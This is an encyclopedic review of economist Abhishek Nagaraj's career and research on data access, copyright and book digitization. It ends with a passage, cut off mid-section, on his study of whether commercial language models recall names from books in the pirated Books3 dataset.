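# Abhishek Nagaraj: his career and his research on data, copyright and AI training

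## Education, appointments and field of research

Abhishek Nagaraj is an associate professor at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley. He is an economist of innovation, a field that studies how people and firms produce, share, protect and pay for new knowledge and technology. He works mainly on data, studying what happens when satellite images, street maps, old magazines or books become easier or harder to use. Since 2024 he has also written about generative AI and the pirated books used to train some language models.

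Nagaraj's work on AI grew out of an earlier question, whether copyright on back issues of a baseball magazine limited what volunteers could add to Wikipedia. He presented early results in July 2012, as a doctoral student, at Wikimania, the yearly conference of Wikipedia's contributors. *Recent research* (2012), in Wikipedia's newspaper The Signpost, noted the presentation, and Meyer's *MIT Economist* (2012), an article in The Atlantic, brought the project to a wider public. A company that trains a language model on books is in roughly the same position as those volunteers, because it wants to build something new from material that other people made and may still own.

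### Education and appointments

Nagaraj earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the College of Engineering, Pune, in 2008 and an MBA at the Indian Institute of Management Calcutta in 2010. His interest in Wikipedia dates from these years. He and three co-authors wrote a 2009 workshop paper on inequalities among Wikipedia's articles, according to his entry in ExpertFile, a directory of experts.

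He then moved to the MIT Sloan School of Management. His 2014 master's thesis, supervised by the economist Scott Stern, was about copyright and Google's scanning of printed matter. MIT issued it as *Does copyright affect reuse?* (2015). He completed his PhD in 2016. Stern chaired the committee, and its other members were Pierre Azoulay, Catherine Tucker and Heidi Williams, according to *TIES*, MIT Sloan's list of theses from its technology and innovation group. The dissertation, *Essays on the Impact of Digital Information on Innovation* (2016), opens with a chapter called "A mapping lens for innovation", followed by three studies: one on copyright and the reuse of a scanned magazine, one on satellite images and gold discoveries, and one on government street data and volunteer mapmakers.

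From 2016 to 2017 Nagaraj was a postdoctoral fellow in digitization at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization with a large network of affiliated economists. He joined Haas as an assistant professor in 2017 and has also been a visitor at Harvard Business School. NBER (2023) appointed him a faculty research fellow in its programme on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship. He has since become a research associate, a rank that NBER reserves for scholars with tenure.

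At Berkeley he directs a research group that began in July 2021 as the Data Innovation Lab, with one chapter at Haas and another at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Matteo Tranchero, an assistant professor at Wharton, co-directs the group. More recent profiles, such as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Abhishek Nagaraj*, call it the Data Innovation and AI Lab.

Several people from Nagaraj's MIT years became his co-authors. He wrote an essay on the economics of maps with Stern, and a 2024 paper on competition in generative AI with Azoulay and Joshua Krieger, who had finished a doctorate in the same MIT group in 2017. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists Stella Jia as his co-author on the 2025 study of pirated books and language models. He and Imke Reimers studied whether Google's book scanning changed the demand for printed copies. Causal Claims,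 another database of economics papers, lists a 2023 study by him and Tranchero of how access to US census data affects economists' research.

Charles River Associates, an economic consultancy, also lists Nagaraj as an academic affiliate in its profile *Abhishek Nagaraj* and offers his expertise on copyright and intellectual property in relation to AI systems. Firms of this kind supply economists to parties in competition and intellectual property disputes, so the affiliation is relevant to readers of his public statements on AI and copyright. The profile names no clients or cases, and the affiliation does not show which side of such a dispute, if any, he has worked for.

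### Reward and access

Economists call a street map a non-rival good because, unlike a loaf of bread, it can be used by one driver without leaving less for the others. They call a good excludable if its owner can keep out people who have not paid. Information such as a map is only partly excludable, because a buyer can often copy it for next to nothing. The first copy can be very expensive, since somebody has to survey the streets.

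Imagine a survey of a region that costs $1 million, after which copies of the map cost nothing to make. Ten mining companies would each pay $150,000 for the map, and a hundred university researchers would each pay $500. At a price of $150,000, the surveyor earns $1.5 million and covers the cost, but the researchers go without the map. At $500, everyone gets the map, but the surveyor earns only $55,000, and nobody would commission another survey on those terms. Charging each buyer what the map is worth to them would avoid the problem, but sellers rarely know enough to do this, or can rarely stop the cheap copies from reaching the rich buyers. This is the trade-off between reward and access. A high price or a strong legal right gives makers a reason to produce but excludes some users, and letting everyone use the work for free may remove that reason.

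In *The Economics of Maps*, Nagaraj and Stern (2020) examine this trade-off for geographic information. They divide a map into its data (locations and what is found there) and its design (how the map displays them). US copyright law protects the particular expression in a database but not the underlying facts, so a rival may reuse the same geography, often at a much lower cost than the original survey. Private firms therefore tend to collect too little map data, which is the economic case for public bodies such as the US Geological Survey. A firm that can protect its data through secrecy or contracts has more reason to collect them, but other distortions appear. The satellite company DigitalGlobe (later Maxar) charged high prices for images that cost almost nothing to reproduce. Commercial satellite coverage is also far denser over cities than over the countryside, and denser over cities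 in rich countries than over those in poor countries.

A map's design is even easier to copy than its data, because a map is made for people to look at. Nagaraj and Stern expect both too little investment in good original designs and too many near-identical products once a design exists. Their extreme example is a treasure map, which leads one party efficiently to the chest if there is only one copy but starts a wasteful race if there are a hundred.

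Stronger rights do not fully solve this problem. At least four organizations, including Google and Microsoft, have each photographed the US road network at street level, with similar results, because none of them can freely copy the others. Nagaraj and Stern treat the duplication as a sign of possible overinvestment. It is wasteful only to the extent that competition among the organizations brings no offsetting benefits, such as lower prices or more recent pictures, and the essay contains no estimate of those benefits. The example shows that protection has costs, but it is not enough to determine how much protection the law should provide.

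The first federal copyright statute, passed in 1790, covered "maps, charts and books". The geographer Jedidiah Morse had told Congress that mapmakers would invest less in their work without protection. Mapmakers have also protected their work by adding invented streets and towns, so they can tell when a competitor has copied the map instead of surveying the ground.

### Training data and fair use

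Training data are the text, images or other material from which an AI model learns. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in very large amounts of text. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The developer needs a copy of the text for this, and if the text is a book still in copyright, the copying raises a legal question even before the model produces any output.

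Training AI models on books also raises the economic question of how to balance access to books with rewards for authors. A novel may take years to write, but its file costs nothing to duplicate, and training a model on it does not prevent anyone else from reading it. Requiring permission for every book could keep useful material out of models, while requiring none could weaken the incentive to write the next book if the copying or its consequences reduce what authors earn. The size of either effect is an empirical question, which is why Nagaraj's research is relevant.

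In the United States a developer that has copied books without permission can plead fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts judge it on four factors:

- The purpose of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial, and whether it adds something new or merely substitutes for the original.
- The nature of the work. Creative works such as novels generally receive more protection than factual ones.
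- The amount taken, which includes the importance of the part as well as its length.
- The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the four factors together without a fixed formula, so a use can fail on one and still be fair overall. Economists can contribute most on the last factor, because it concerns a loss that is measurable in principle. Measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the copying.

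### Data as a map

Nagaraj describes his research by comparing data and AI tools to maps. According to the profile by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, these tools can guide people to better decisions but can also distort those decisions. He develops the comparison most fully in his essay with Stern, which begins with an example of an inaccurate map.

Henricus Martellus, a German cartographer working in Florence, drew a map of the world around 1489. He placed the southern tip of Africa at 45 degrees south, when it is at about 34, and stretched Eurasia from 180 degrees of longitude to 240. Both errors made sailing west look more attractive, because the route around Africa appeared longer than it was and Japan appeared much closer to Europe across the Atlantic. Historians believe that Columbus consulted the map when planning his voyages. This is weak evidence that the map caused them,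 since nobody can observe what Columbus would have done with a better one.

In more recent cases, better information guided decisions. Italian authorities compared satellite images with their land records and found more than 2 million undeclared "ghost buildings", and the crackdown that followed raised tax revenue by €472 million over four years. In the suburbs of Athens, the government's count of swimming pools rose from 324 to 16,974 once officials looked from above. London's Underground map, by contrast, misled some passengers. Those going from Paddington to Bond Street could change at Baker Street or Notting Hill Gate. The route through Notting Hill Gate was on average 15 percent slower, yet more than 30 percent of passengers took it, because the map draws Notting Hill Gate south of Paddington instead of west, which makes the two routes look equally long.

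Some maps also change the places they describe. During the Great Depression, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal agency, graded neighbourhoods by the risk of lending there. Neighbourhoods with poor grades had more racial segregation and lower home ownership in later decades. The agency was describing segregation that already existed, but according to Nagaraj and Stern, its maps also helped deepen it.

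Nagaraj and Stern explain what maps show by the mapmaker's circumstances: the cost of making the map, the demand for it, competition and intellectual property, technology, and the aims of the organization that pays. Before digital maps, the standard guide to Los Angeles was an atlas of over 3,000 pages that covered the whole city in equal detail, while New York's maps enlarged a few parts of Manhattan where most users were going. Disney's free map of its Florida resort leaves out a major state highway along the western edge and shows neighbouring homes and rival hotels as wilderness. In commercial areas, Google's map is usually more detailed than OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, but OpenStreetMap's volunteers have produced better maps of refugee camps.

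Errors in maps can also persist after their original cause is gone, because mapmakers copy from older maps. A Spanish expedition had indicated by 1539 that Baja California was a peninsula, and early maps showed it as one. In the early 1600s European mapmakers began to draw California as an island, and they copied one another's mistake for generations.

Most of this is illustration, and Nagaraj and Stern present the essay as a framework for future research. They acknowledge a serious difficulty in measuring what a map omits, which is that it requires an independent record of what is there. Nagaraj had such a record in a study of the review site Yelp with Michael Luca and Gauri Subramani, which checked Yelp's restaurant listings against tax records. The listings covered only about 60 percent of the businesses. A collection of training data is like a map in that somebody chose what to include,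 for reasons of cost, law or convenience, and a user of the finished model cannot easily see what is missing.

### Natural experiments

Comparing places with and without a map or dataset is not enough to show its effect. Companies survey regions where they already expect to find gold, and libraries scan books that readers already want. If the mapped regions later yield more gold, the map may have helped, or the surveyors may have chosen promising regions.

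One way around this is a natural experiment, in which an accident of law, timing or technology gives some cases access but not similar ones, so that researchers can estimate the effect of access. In 2014, a strike closed part of the London Underground and forced regular passengers to try other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems, whose study Nagaraj and Stern describe, found that some of these passengers had been using an inferior route, and that the share was larger where the official map was more distorted. The passengers had not chosen to experiment, so the result does not depend on commuters who were curious enough to try new routes on their own.

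Nagaraj built the whole dissertation on accidents like this. Clouds and technical faults spoiled some satellite images but not others. A change in copyright status separated some issues of a single magazine from others. An error in handling census data left about 40 percent of OpenStreetMap's US map without the accurate streets that the rest received.

A common way to use such an accident is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much each group changed over the same period and subtracts one change from the other. If discoveries rise by 10 percent in regions with new images and by 4 percent in regions still waiting for them, the estimated effect of the images is 6 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as the price of gold. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without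 the accident. No one can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether the groups were moving in parallel in earlier years. Even a convincing estimate may not apply to other settings. A result about magazine pictures on Wikipedia is evidence about copyright and reuse, but the size of the effect may differ for novels and language models.

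## Natural experiments on access to data and books

### Copyright and a baseball magazine

In December 2008 Google Books, Google's project to scan the world's printed books, put every issue of the magazine Baseball Digest from 1940 to 2008 online with the publisher's consent. Anyone could read them for free, but the right to reuse their contents depended on the date of the issue. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, a publisher received 28 years of protection and could apply for another 28. The publisher of Baseball Digest never applied for any issue from before 1964, so these issues fell into the public domain, where anyone may copy them. Works from 1964 onwards received their second term automatically. The December 1963 issue therefore lost its protection after 28 years, while the January 1964 issue was still in copyright in 2012, when Nagaraj stopped collecting data.

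Because Google scanned both groups of issues on the same day, the comparison separates the right to reuse a work from the ability to read it. Nagaraj measured reuse on Wikipedia, whose contributors must cite published sources and whose software keeps every past version of every page. He took the pages as they stood on 1 December of each year from 2004 to 2012 and counted their citations to Baseball Digest, grouped by the year in which the cited issue appeared. At the start both groups had almost none. By 2012 they had moved far apart, and the whole gap was in pictures:

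| Average citations per year of issues, 2012 | Issues before 1964 (public domain) | Issues of 1964–1984 (in copyright) |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | 20.95 | 10.33 |
| Images | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Text | 10.95 | 10.24 |

In the abstract, Nagaraj writes that copyright reduced citations "by up to 135%". This cannot be literally true, since no count can fall by more than 100 percent. The figure comes from a difference-in-differences estimate. After the scanning, each year of public-domain issues gained about 5.6 more citations than each year of copyrighted issues. Nagaraj divides this by 4.2, the average for the whole sample, which includes the years before 2009, when there were very few citations. The 135 percent is therefore a gain for the public-domain issues, measured against a low average. Measured against the citations that public-domain issues received, the loss due to copyright is about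 half on the 2012 figures. Nagaraj also gives an estimate based on logarithms, which he recommends to readers who want a more conservative figure. By that estimate, the gain is about 32 percent, equivalent to a loss of about a quarter.

The gap opened late. The two groups were still close in 2009 and 2010, and an estimate that uses only the years 2006 to 2010 is too small to distinguish from zero. One experienced Wikipedia editor told Nagaraj in an interview that he or she learned around 2010 that the early issues were free to use, after seeing a picture from the magazine on another player's page. A few such editors then did much of the work. The delay does little to weaken the conclusion that copyright mattered, because a general revival of interest in old players would not produce a jump between neighbouring years. Issues from 1963 gained about 51 citations and issues from 1964 about 17,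 though this pair exaggerates the typical gap because no other year gained more than 1963. But the size of the effect depends on how quickly a small community of editors learned the law and how hard they then worked.

Text and images differ because a contributor can restate an article's facts without infringing copyright but can't paraphrase a photograph. Wikipedia's page on Felipe Alou used his picture from the December 1963 issue. Johnny Callison's picture appeared in January 1964, and nobody reused it. The average in the table works out to two image citations across all 21 years of copyrighted issues.

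Jessica Silbey, a legal scholar who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell in 2017, found this the most interesting and most puzzling result. People copy photographs all over the internet with little regard for copyright, and the creative communities in her own research often followed copying customs that did not match the law. Wikipedia's editors may be unusually careful. Nagaraj answers that large commercial platforms also police copyright, citing Apple's rejection of about 1,000 applications in August 2009 for using copyrighted images and books. This makes the result plausible for organizations that have something to lose in court, but it is weaker evidence about individuals or about companies that choose to copy material and defend the copying later.

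Nagaraj then asked whether readers lost anything, since editors might have found equally good material elsewhere. He followed the pages of 541 players nominated for the Baseball Hall of Fame, comparing those who debuted before 1964 with those who debuted later. After the scanning, pages on the earlier players gained about 20 more visits a month, on an average of 101, which is the 20 percent effect on traffic reported in the abstract. This result is less secure than the one for citations. Wikipedia's traffic data began only in 2007, so there is little way to check whether traffic to the two groups was moving in parallel before the scanning. The estimate also falls to about 17 visits, with a wide margin of error, when Nagaraj allows separate trends for pages on better and worse players.

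The gains in traffic went to less famous players. Nagaraj ranked the players by all-star appearances. Public-domain status made no measurable difference for the top quarter, presumably because the stars were already well covered by other sources, but it added about 35 visits a month for the bottom quarter. Even these players were good enough for a Hall of Fame nomination, so they were obscure only in comparison with the stars. The corresponding differences for images are too imprecise to be conclusive.

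The study measures only the access side of the trade-off between reward and access. It does not estimate how much the publisher would lose if it could not charge for its archive, or how that would affect the next issue of the magazine. Nagaraj asked the publisher several times about licensing old material and received no reply, which he takes as a sign that the archive earned little. His results apply most directly to laws that lengthen copyright on existing works, such as the one Congress passed in 1998, because a longer term cannot affect whether those works get written.

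### Google Books and the sale of printed books

Authors and publishers sued Google over its book scanning, arguing that free digital copies would replace sales. Google replied that people who found a book by searching would buy it. Both effects can occur, and the net change in sales depends on which is larger.

Nagaraj and Reimers (2023), in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, measured how digitization affected loans and sales of physical books at Harvard's Widener Library, one of Google's first partners. Harvard was worried about copyright claims and lent Google only books in the public domain, which for American books meant those published before 1923. Google scanned them from 2005 to 2009. A Harvard official told the two economists that books went to the scanning facility "shelf by shelf", with no selection except that those in Roman script had priority. When a book went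 online therefore depended largely on its place in the library. Nagaraj and Reimers compared each scanned book's loans and sales before and after scanning with those of books Google had not yet scanned, or never scanned. Their loan data cover 88,006 books, of which Google scanned 37,743. Their sales data cover only 9,204 books in English with at least four loans, because each title had to be matched by hand to a commercial database.

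In the published paper, scanning raised sales of printed copies by 4.8 percent. It raised the chance that a book sold at least one copy in a given year by 7.7 percentage points, when the average chance was about 16 percent. Loans from Harvard's libraries fell by about 5 percent.

The 2019 draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2019), reported much larger effects, with sales rising by about 35 percent and loans falling by about 37 percent. Both versions cover the same books and years, but the preferred statistical model changed. The draft used a Poisson regression, a model for counts in which books that sell many copies have great influence, and its sales estimate was only borderline significant. The published paper uses the logarithm of sales plus one, which gives far more influence to the many books that sell little or nothing. The draft also included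 an estimate of this type, about 4 percent, and the published paper keeps the 35 percent estimate among its robustness checks.

Neither percentage is a very reliable measure of the effect on sales. Because zero has no logarithm, Nagaraj and Reimers added one copy to every book's sales, and that amount is arbitrary. In their online appendix, adding a tenth of a copy instead raises the 4.8 percent to 21 percent, and adding a hundredth raises it to 43 percent. The finding about the chance of any sale does not depend on this choice. For every 100 scanned books, about eight more sold at least one copy in a given year. Scanning also made a book more likely to pass other low thresholds, up to about five copies a year, but had no clear effect on the chance of selling in larger numbers.

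The draft's figure seems to describe the fall in loans better. According to the published paper, the chance that a book was borrowed in a given year fell by 6.1 percentage points, and only about 17 percent of books were borrowed in an average year, so the drop was roughly a third. Free scans replaced a good part of the library's lending, even though sales outside the library rose.

Nagaraj and Reimers attribute the contrast to discovery. Harvard's readers already had a catalogue and hundreds of specialist librarians, so searchable scans helped them find little that they couldn't have found otherwise, and some of them read the scan instead of borrowing the book. The general public had no such help. If this is right, scanning should help little-known books most. Among books that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in 2003 and 2004, sales rose by more than 30 percent, though this group has fewer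 than 300 titles. Among books that had sold more than 500, the estimate is negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Scanning one of an author's books also raised sales of the author's other books, including those still in copyright that Google had not scanned at Harvard. This is good evidence that readers were discovering authors, because a free copy of one book doesn't replace a different book.

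Loans fell more among borrowers without a Harvard affiliation than among Harvard's own staff and students, which fits the discovery explanation less well because staff and students had the best access to the librarians. Nagaraj and Reimers suggest that outsiders had more trouble borrowing a book and so had more reason to switch to the scan. That is plausible, but it means that convenience, as well as the lack of a need for discovery, helps explain the loan results.

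Scanning a book also led to about two additional editions a year, nearly all from independent publishers, which could now find forgotten texts without a research department. List prices of new editions did not change. In the published paper, the new editions account for about half of the increase in sales, up from only a small part in the draft.

### How far the sales result reaches

Christopher Buccafusco, a legal scholar who reviewed the 2019 draft for Jotwell, concluded that both sides in the Google Books dispute had been partly right. In the draft, the popular titles that publishers feared for lost about 10 percent of their sales, while the forgotten works that supporters of scanning cared about gained about 40 percent. He therefore doubted that the study would change the legal debate much, but thought it might encourage publishers to license unpopular books cheaply while holding back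 the popular ones.

Buccafusco also objected to one of the checks in the draft, which compares books from just before 1923 with books from just after. Sales of the older, scanned books did better between 2003–04 and 2010–11. But the 2008 recession fell between those dates, and newer books cost more, so people short of money might have borrowed them instead of buying them, which could explain the difference without Google's scanning. This is a fair criticism of the 1923 comparison, which Nagaraj and Reimers kept in the published version, with an estimated gain of about 28 percent. It applies less to the main result, because sales still rise by about 5 percent when they drop all the copyrighted books and compare only public-domain books scanned earlier with those scanned later.

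The larger difficulty is that every book Google scanned at Harvard was out of copyright. No living author depended on its sales, and any publisher could reprint it without permission. About half of the sales gain came from such reprints, which would need a licence if the book were in copyright. The closest evidence on modern books comes from Amazon's "Search Inside the Book", which lets customers search a text but read only part of it. In a sample of 11,166 books, titles with this feature had about 214 more reviews than other books by the same author, compared with an average of 554. But publishers choose which books to include, and may choose the ones they expect to sell.

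The researchers' estimate of the benefit to publishers also overstates what a typical publisher gained. They apply a 5 percent increase to average sales of about 5,000 copies per book over nine years and arrive at $3,750 in extra profit, against a scanning cost of about $16. But a few bestsellers produce the high average, and the median book in the sample sold nothing. The 5 percent increase also doesn't apply evenly, since the scanning effect was strongest among books with small sales and absent among popular ones.

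Nagaraj has since drawn on the Google Books result in the debate about AI and copyright, but chatbots may affect book sales differently. Someone who searches Google Books gets a title, an author and a page, and reading a whole book there is inconvenient, so buying a copy is a natural next step. A chatbot can answer the question directly without naming any book, and the answer may be all the reader wanted. Nagaraj and Reimers write that the net effect depends on how good the digital substitute is and how well the technology helps people find the original. A language model could be a closer substitute than Google Books and lead fewer readers to the original, but the Harvard data can't be used to test whether it does.

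### Satellite images and census records

In his studies of data, Nagaraj asks a similar question where there are no authors to compensate. Landsat is a US satellite programme that has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. Geologists can use its images to look for rock formations where gold is likely. Clouds and technical faults left gaps in the coverage, which Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, used to compare discoveries in regions with and without usable images. Firms were almost twice as likely to report a new gold deposit in a region once it had usable images.

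The gain was especially large for small exploration companies, known as juniors, and the published version, Nagaraj (2022), focuses on this difference. Established companies can pay for their own surveys, while newcomers often cannot, so free public data reduce newcomers' risk more. In an earlier abstract, for *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, Nagaraj also reported larger effects in regions with strong local institutions, where images are more useful because companies can count on keeping what they find.

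This doubling comes from a comparison between regions. If companies moved their drilling budgets from unmapped regions to mapped ones, some of the extra discoveries would have replaced discoveries elsewhere, and the worldwide gain would be smaller than the difference between regions.

In *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science* (2020), Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan also studied how access to the same images affected scientific research. When Landsat images became cheaper and easier to share, scientists published more research based on them. Researchers in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately, and the research covered a wider range of places and topics.

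Nagaraj and Tranchero's 2023 study examines how access to census data affects research in their own field, economics. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on firms and households, and approved researchers may use them only at secure sites called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The network grew city by city, so some economists had a centre nearby years before others did. Empirical economists with local access published more in leading journals, and policy documents cited their work more often. Some of the benefit reached colleagues who never used the records. The location of centres is less random than cloud cover, because universities have to seek a centre and help pay for it, and those that do may also be investing in empirical economics in other ways.

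### When data make search worse

More data do not always lead to more discovery. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), which Nagaraj wrote with colleagues including Hoelzemann, Manso and Tranchero, identifies when accurate information leaves a group of searchers worse off. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

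Suppose five prospectors can dig at five sites over two seasons. Each site has a 60 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 20 percent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 10. Everyone who digs at a site receives its full value, even if others dig there too, and all results become public at the end of the first season.

- **No data.** The prospectors spread out over the five sites and earn 3 each on average in the first season. They then all move to the best site. There is a 67 percent chance that at least one site is worth 10, and the second season brings about 8 on average. The total is about 11 each.
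- **A map shows that one site is worth 5.** A prospector who digs there twice earns 10. One who tries an unknown site first can expect only 3 instead of 5, which costs 2. In return there is a one-in-five chance of finding a site worth 10, which would add 5 in the second season, or 1 on average. Staying is better, so all five stay. Each earns 10, and nobody ever finds the best site.

Each prospector in the second case acts in their own interest by leaving the exploring to somebody else. A single explorer would pay the whole cost of 2 for an average benefit of 1, although all five prospectors would get that benefit, for a total of 5. A map of a worthless site would do less harm than the map of the fairly good one, because the prospectors would explore the other four sites and earn about 10.3 each. A map of a site worth 10 would be best, because they would earn 20 each.

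The harm therefore requires a known option that is good enough to attract everyone but much worse than the best. It also depends on followers sharing fully in what others find. If followers receive much less than those who arrive first, people have more reason to explore and the effect weakens.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in which groups of players chose among five options over two rounds. Groups earned 5 percent less when told the value of a medium option than when told nothing, and were 56 percent less likely to find the best outcome. Information about a poor option made no significant difference, and information about a very good one helped.

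They then looked for the same pattern in research between 1980 and 2019 on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. They classified early findings as low, medium or high in value using a database that scores the strength of the evidence connecting each gene to each disease. If scientists had found a medium-value gene for a disease before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early findings had been low in value. On average, a medium-value finding delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years.

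This comparison could mislead if the diseases differed in other ways, for example if some had no better gene to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used the overlap between human and mouse genes. A human gene is cheaper to study if laboratory mice have it too, so scientists tend to examine shared genes first, whether or not these are the most important ones for a disease. Early findings that were promising because of this overlap also reduced later breakthroughs. This reasoning holds only if the overlap affects breakthroughs solely through the early findings, which is hard to verify, since being able to study a gene in mice can also make later research easier. As in the model, the effect was weaker for diseases on which more scientists were competing.

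## Testing language models for the effect of pirated books

Nagaraj's study of *Baseball Digest* relied on Wikipedia's citations, but language models have no comparable record of their sources. If a model correctly answers who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the answer may come from the novel, an encyclopedia or thousands of web pages, and probably from more than one of these. To connect models' answers with their training data without such a record, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested in *Cloze Encounters* whether commercial models answered more accurately about a book if it was in Books3, a collection of pirated books assembled for training language models.

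### Books3 and the missing names

Shawn Presser, a member of the online data-sharing community, took the books in Books3 from Bibliotik, a "shadow library" of pirated e-books. He wanted to recreate the kind of data that OpenAI was thought to have used for GPT-3. Books3 contains roughly 196,000 books, including more than 30,000 from Penguin Random House and its imprints and 14,000 from HarperCollins. Jia and Nagaraj date it to October 2022, but this must be a mistake, because it is part of the Pile, a larger training dataset that came out in 2020. Most developers do not disclose whether they used Books3, but Meta is known to have used it for its Llama models.

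The test, called name cloze, comes from *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took short passages of fiction that contained one character's name and no other names, removed the name and asked a model to supply it. The task is nearly impossible for someone who doesn't know the book. One researcher who tried it without looking anything up got every answer wrong, and always answering "Mary" would be right 0.6 percent of the time. GPT-4 supplied 98 percent of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent in the first Harry Potter novel. This is evidence of memorization, meaning that a model has retained specific content from its training data, as distinct from general skill learned from it.

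Jia and Nagaraj applied the test to many more books. They began with catalogue records for 794,081 books and matched them with Goodreads, a website where readers rate and review books. They needed each book's full text to make the passages, and took it from LibGen, another shadow library. The final sample had 12,916 books, 49 percent of them in Books3. Half of the books were published after about 2004, and about 70 percent of those with a known genre are nonfiction.

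For each book, they selected up to 100 passages, removed one name from each, and gave the passages to six models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The prompt did not mention the book's title and required a guess even if the model was uncertain. In a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, for example, the right answer was "Grover". A book's score is the share of names that the model got right.

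This version of the test is easier than the original because the missing name can also be a place, an organization or a vehicle. Someone who has never read the book can sometimes guess "London" from the rest of the sentence. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right less than 2 percent of the time on the bestsellers that Chang and colleagues tested, but 12 percent of the time in the new sample. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the books differ, but much of the 12 percent is probably guessing, so the average score is weak evidence of memorization. Comparing two groups of books gives better evidence, as long as the names in one group are not easier to guess than those in the other.

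### Publication year as an instrument

Simply comparing the books in Books3 with the others would be misleading. *The Catcher in the Rye* is in Books3, but people quote and summarize it all over the web, so a model could learn its characters' names without the novel. If Bibliotik's users mostly collected books that people talk about, models would score better on Books3 titles even if no developer had used the dataset.

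Jia and Nagaraj try to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable. This is something that changes the chance of a book being in Books3 but has no other connection with how well a model knows the book. They use the year of publication. Books from 2000 to 2019 make up almost 80 percent of Books3, and 2013 and 2014 alone account for almost 14 percent, probably because Bibliotik was especially active around then. For each year *t*, the instrument is:

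Share(*t*) = number of Books3 titles first published in year *t* ÷ number of all Books3 titles

The estimate then has two stages.

1. **Predict whether a book is in Books3.** The equation is: In Books3 = *a* + *b* × Share(*t*) + error. The estimate of *b* is about 7.7. The share for 2013 or 2014 is about 0.07, so a book from one of those years is about 54 percentage points more likely to be in Books3 than a book from a year with a share near zero.
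2. **Compare scores with the prediction.** The equation is: Accuracy = *c* + *d* × predicted chance + error. The number *d* is the estimated effect of being in Books3. Because the prediction uses only the year, it does not reflect how famous a particular book is.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *d* is 0.0284. The model supplied about 1.5 more names per hundred for books from a year like 2013 than for books from years that Books3 hardly covers. Only about 54% of the first group are in Books3 because of their year, so the effect of a book being in Books3 is 1.5 divided by 0.54, or about 2.8 more names per hundred.

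### Results for the six models

An effect of nearly three more names per hundred, on an average of about twelve, is an increase of 23 percent.

| Model | Average accuracy | Estimated effect of Books3 | Increase over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 point | 7% |
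| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | not distinguishable from zero |

The February 2025 draft and the May 2025 version have the same sample and main results. The last column is less informative than the one before it, because the averages include names that a model could guess without knowing the book. Research credits from OpenAI paid for part of the work. There is no obvious sign that this favoured the company, since its own models show the largest effect of pirated books.

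The estimates are probably less precise than they look. Jia and Nagaraj calculate their standard errors as if the 12,916 books were independent, but the instrument has only one value for each year, and books from the same year may have other things in common. This matters most for Claude and Gemini, whose estimates are only about twice their standard errors, compared with more than five times for the two OpenAI models.

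The differences between companies also depend on the method. As a check, Jia and Nagaraj compare books published from 2011 to 2020 with all other books, without the two stages. The gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 3.1 points, close to the main estimate. For Llama 70B, Claude and Gemini it is about 3 points, two to three times the main estimate, and even Llama 8B has a clear gap of 1.1 points on an average of 4. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI's models depended more on Books3 than the others did. The null result for Llama 8B is also not evidence that Books3 was missing from its training data, because smaller models retain less of what they train on.

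Jia and Nagaraj divided the sample into four groups by popularity on Goodreads and found that the benefit of being in Books3 was greater in the less popular groups. Their explanation is that a model can learn about a well-known novel from reviews, summaries and study guides, but the only detailed source for an obscure book may be the book itself.

For the most popular books, with more than 1,000 ratings, the estimated effect is negative. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling and suggest that having the full text might hurt a model's recall. A simpler explanation may be the influence of old classics. Books3 has few titles from any one year of the nineteenth century, but famous novels from that time are free to copy and appear all over the web. Most of the books GPT-4 recalled best in the study by Chang and colleagues came out before 1928. A bestseller from 2014 would seem poorly recalled compared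 with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, even if Books3 had helped. Repeating the estimate without pre-1928 books would test this explanation.

Models usually memorize famous books most heavily, because the text of those books appears many times in the training data, even though the measured effect is larger for obscure books. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. Short prompts can extract less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim* from the same model, although Meta trained on both books. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, sued Meta over its use of his books. The amount also varies between models of similar size. Short prompts can extract about half of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 6 percent from Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese model. An average effect across thousands of books is therefore a poor guide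 to how much of a particular author's work a particular model has memorized.

### Other explanations for the effect of publication year

The method works only if publication year affects a model's knowledge of a book through Books3 and in no other way. One reason for doubt is that other shadow libraries may have collected many books from the same years as Bibliotik. A model trained on one of those libraries but not on Books3 would then show the same pattern.

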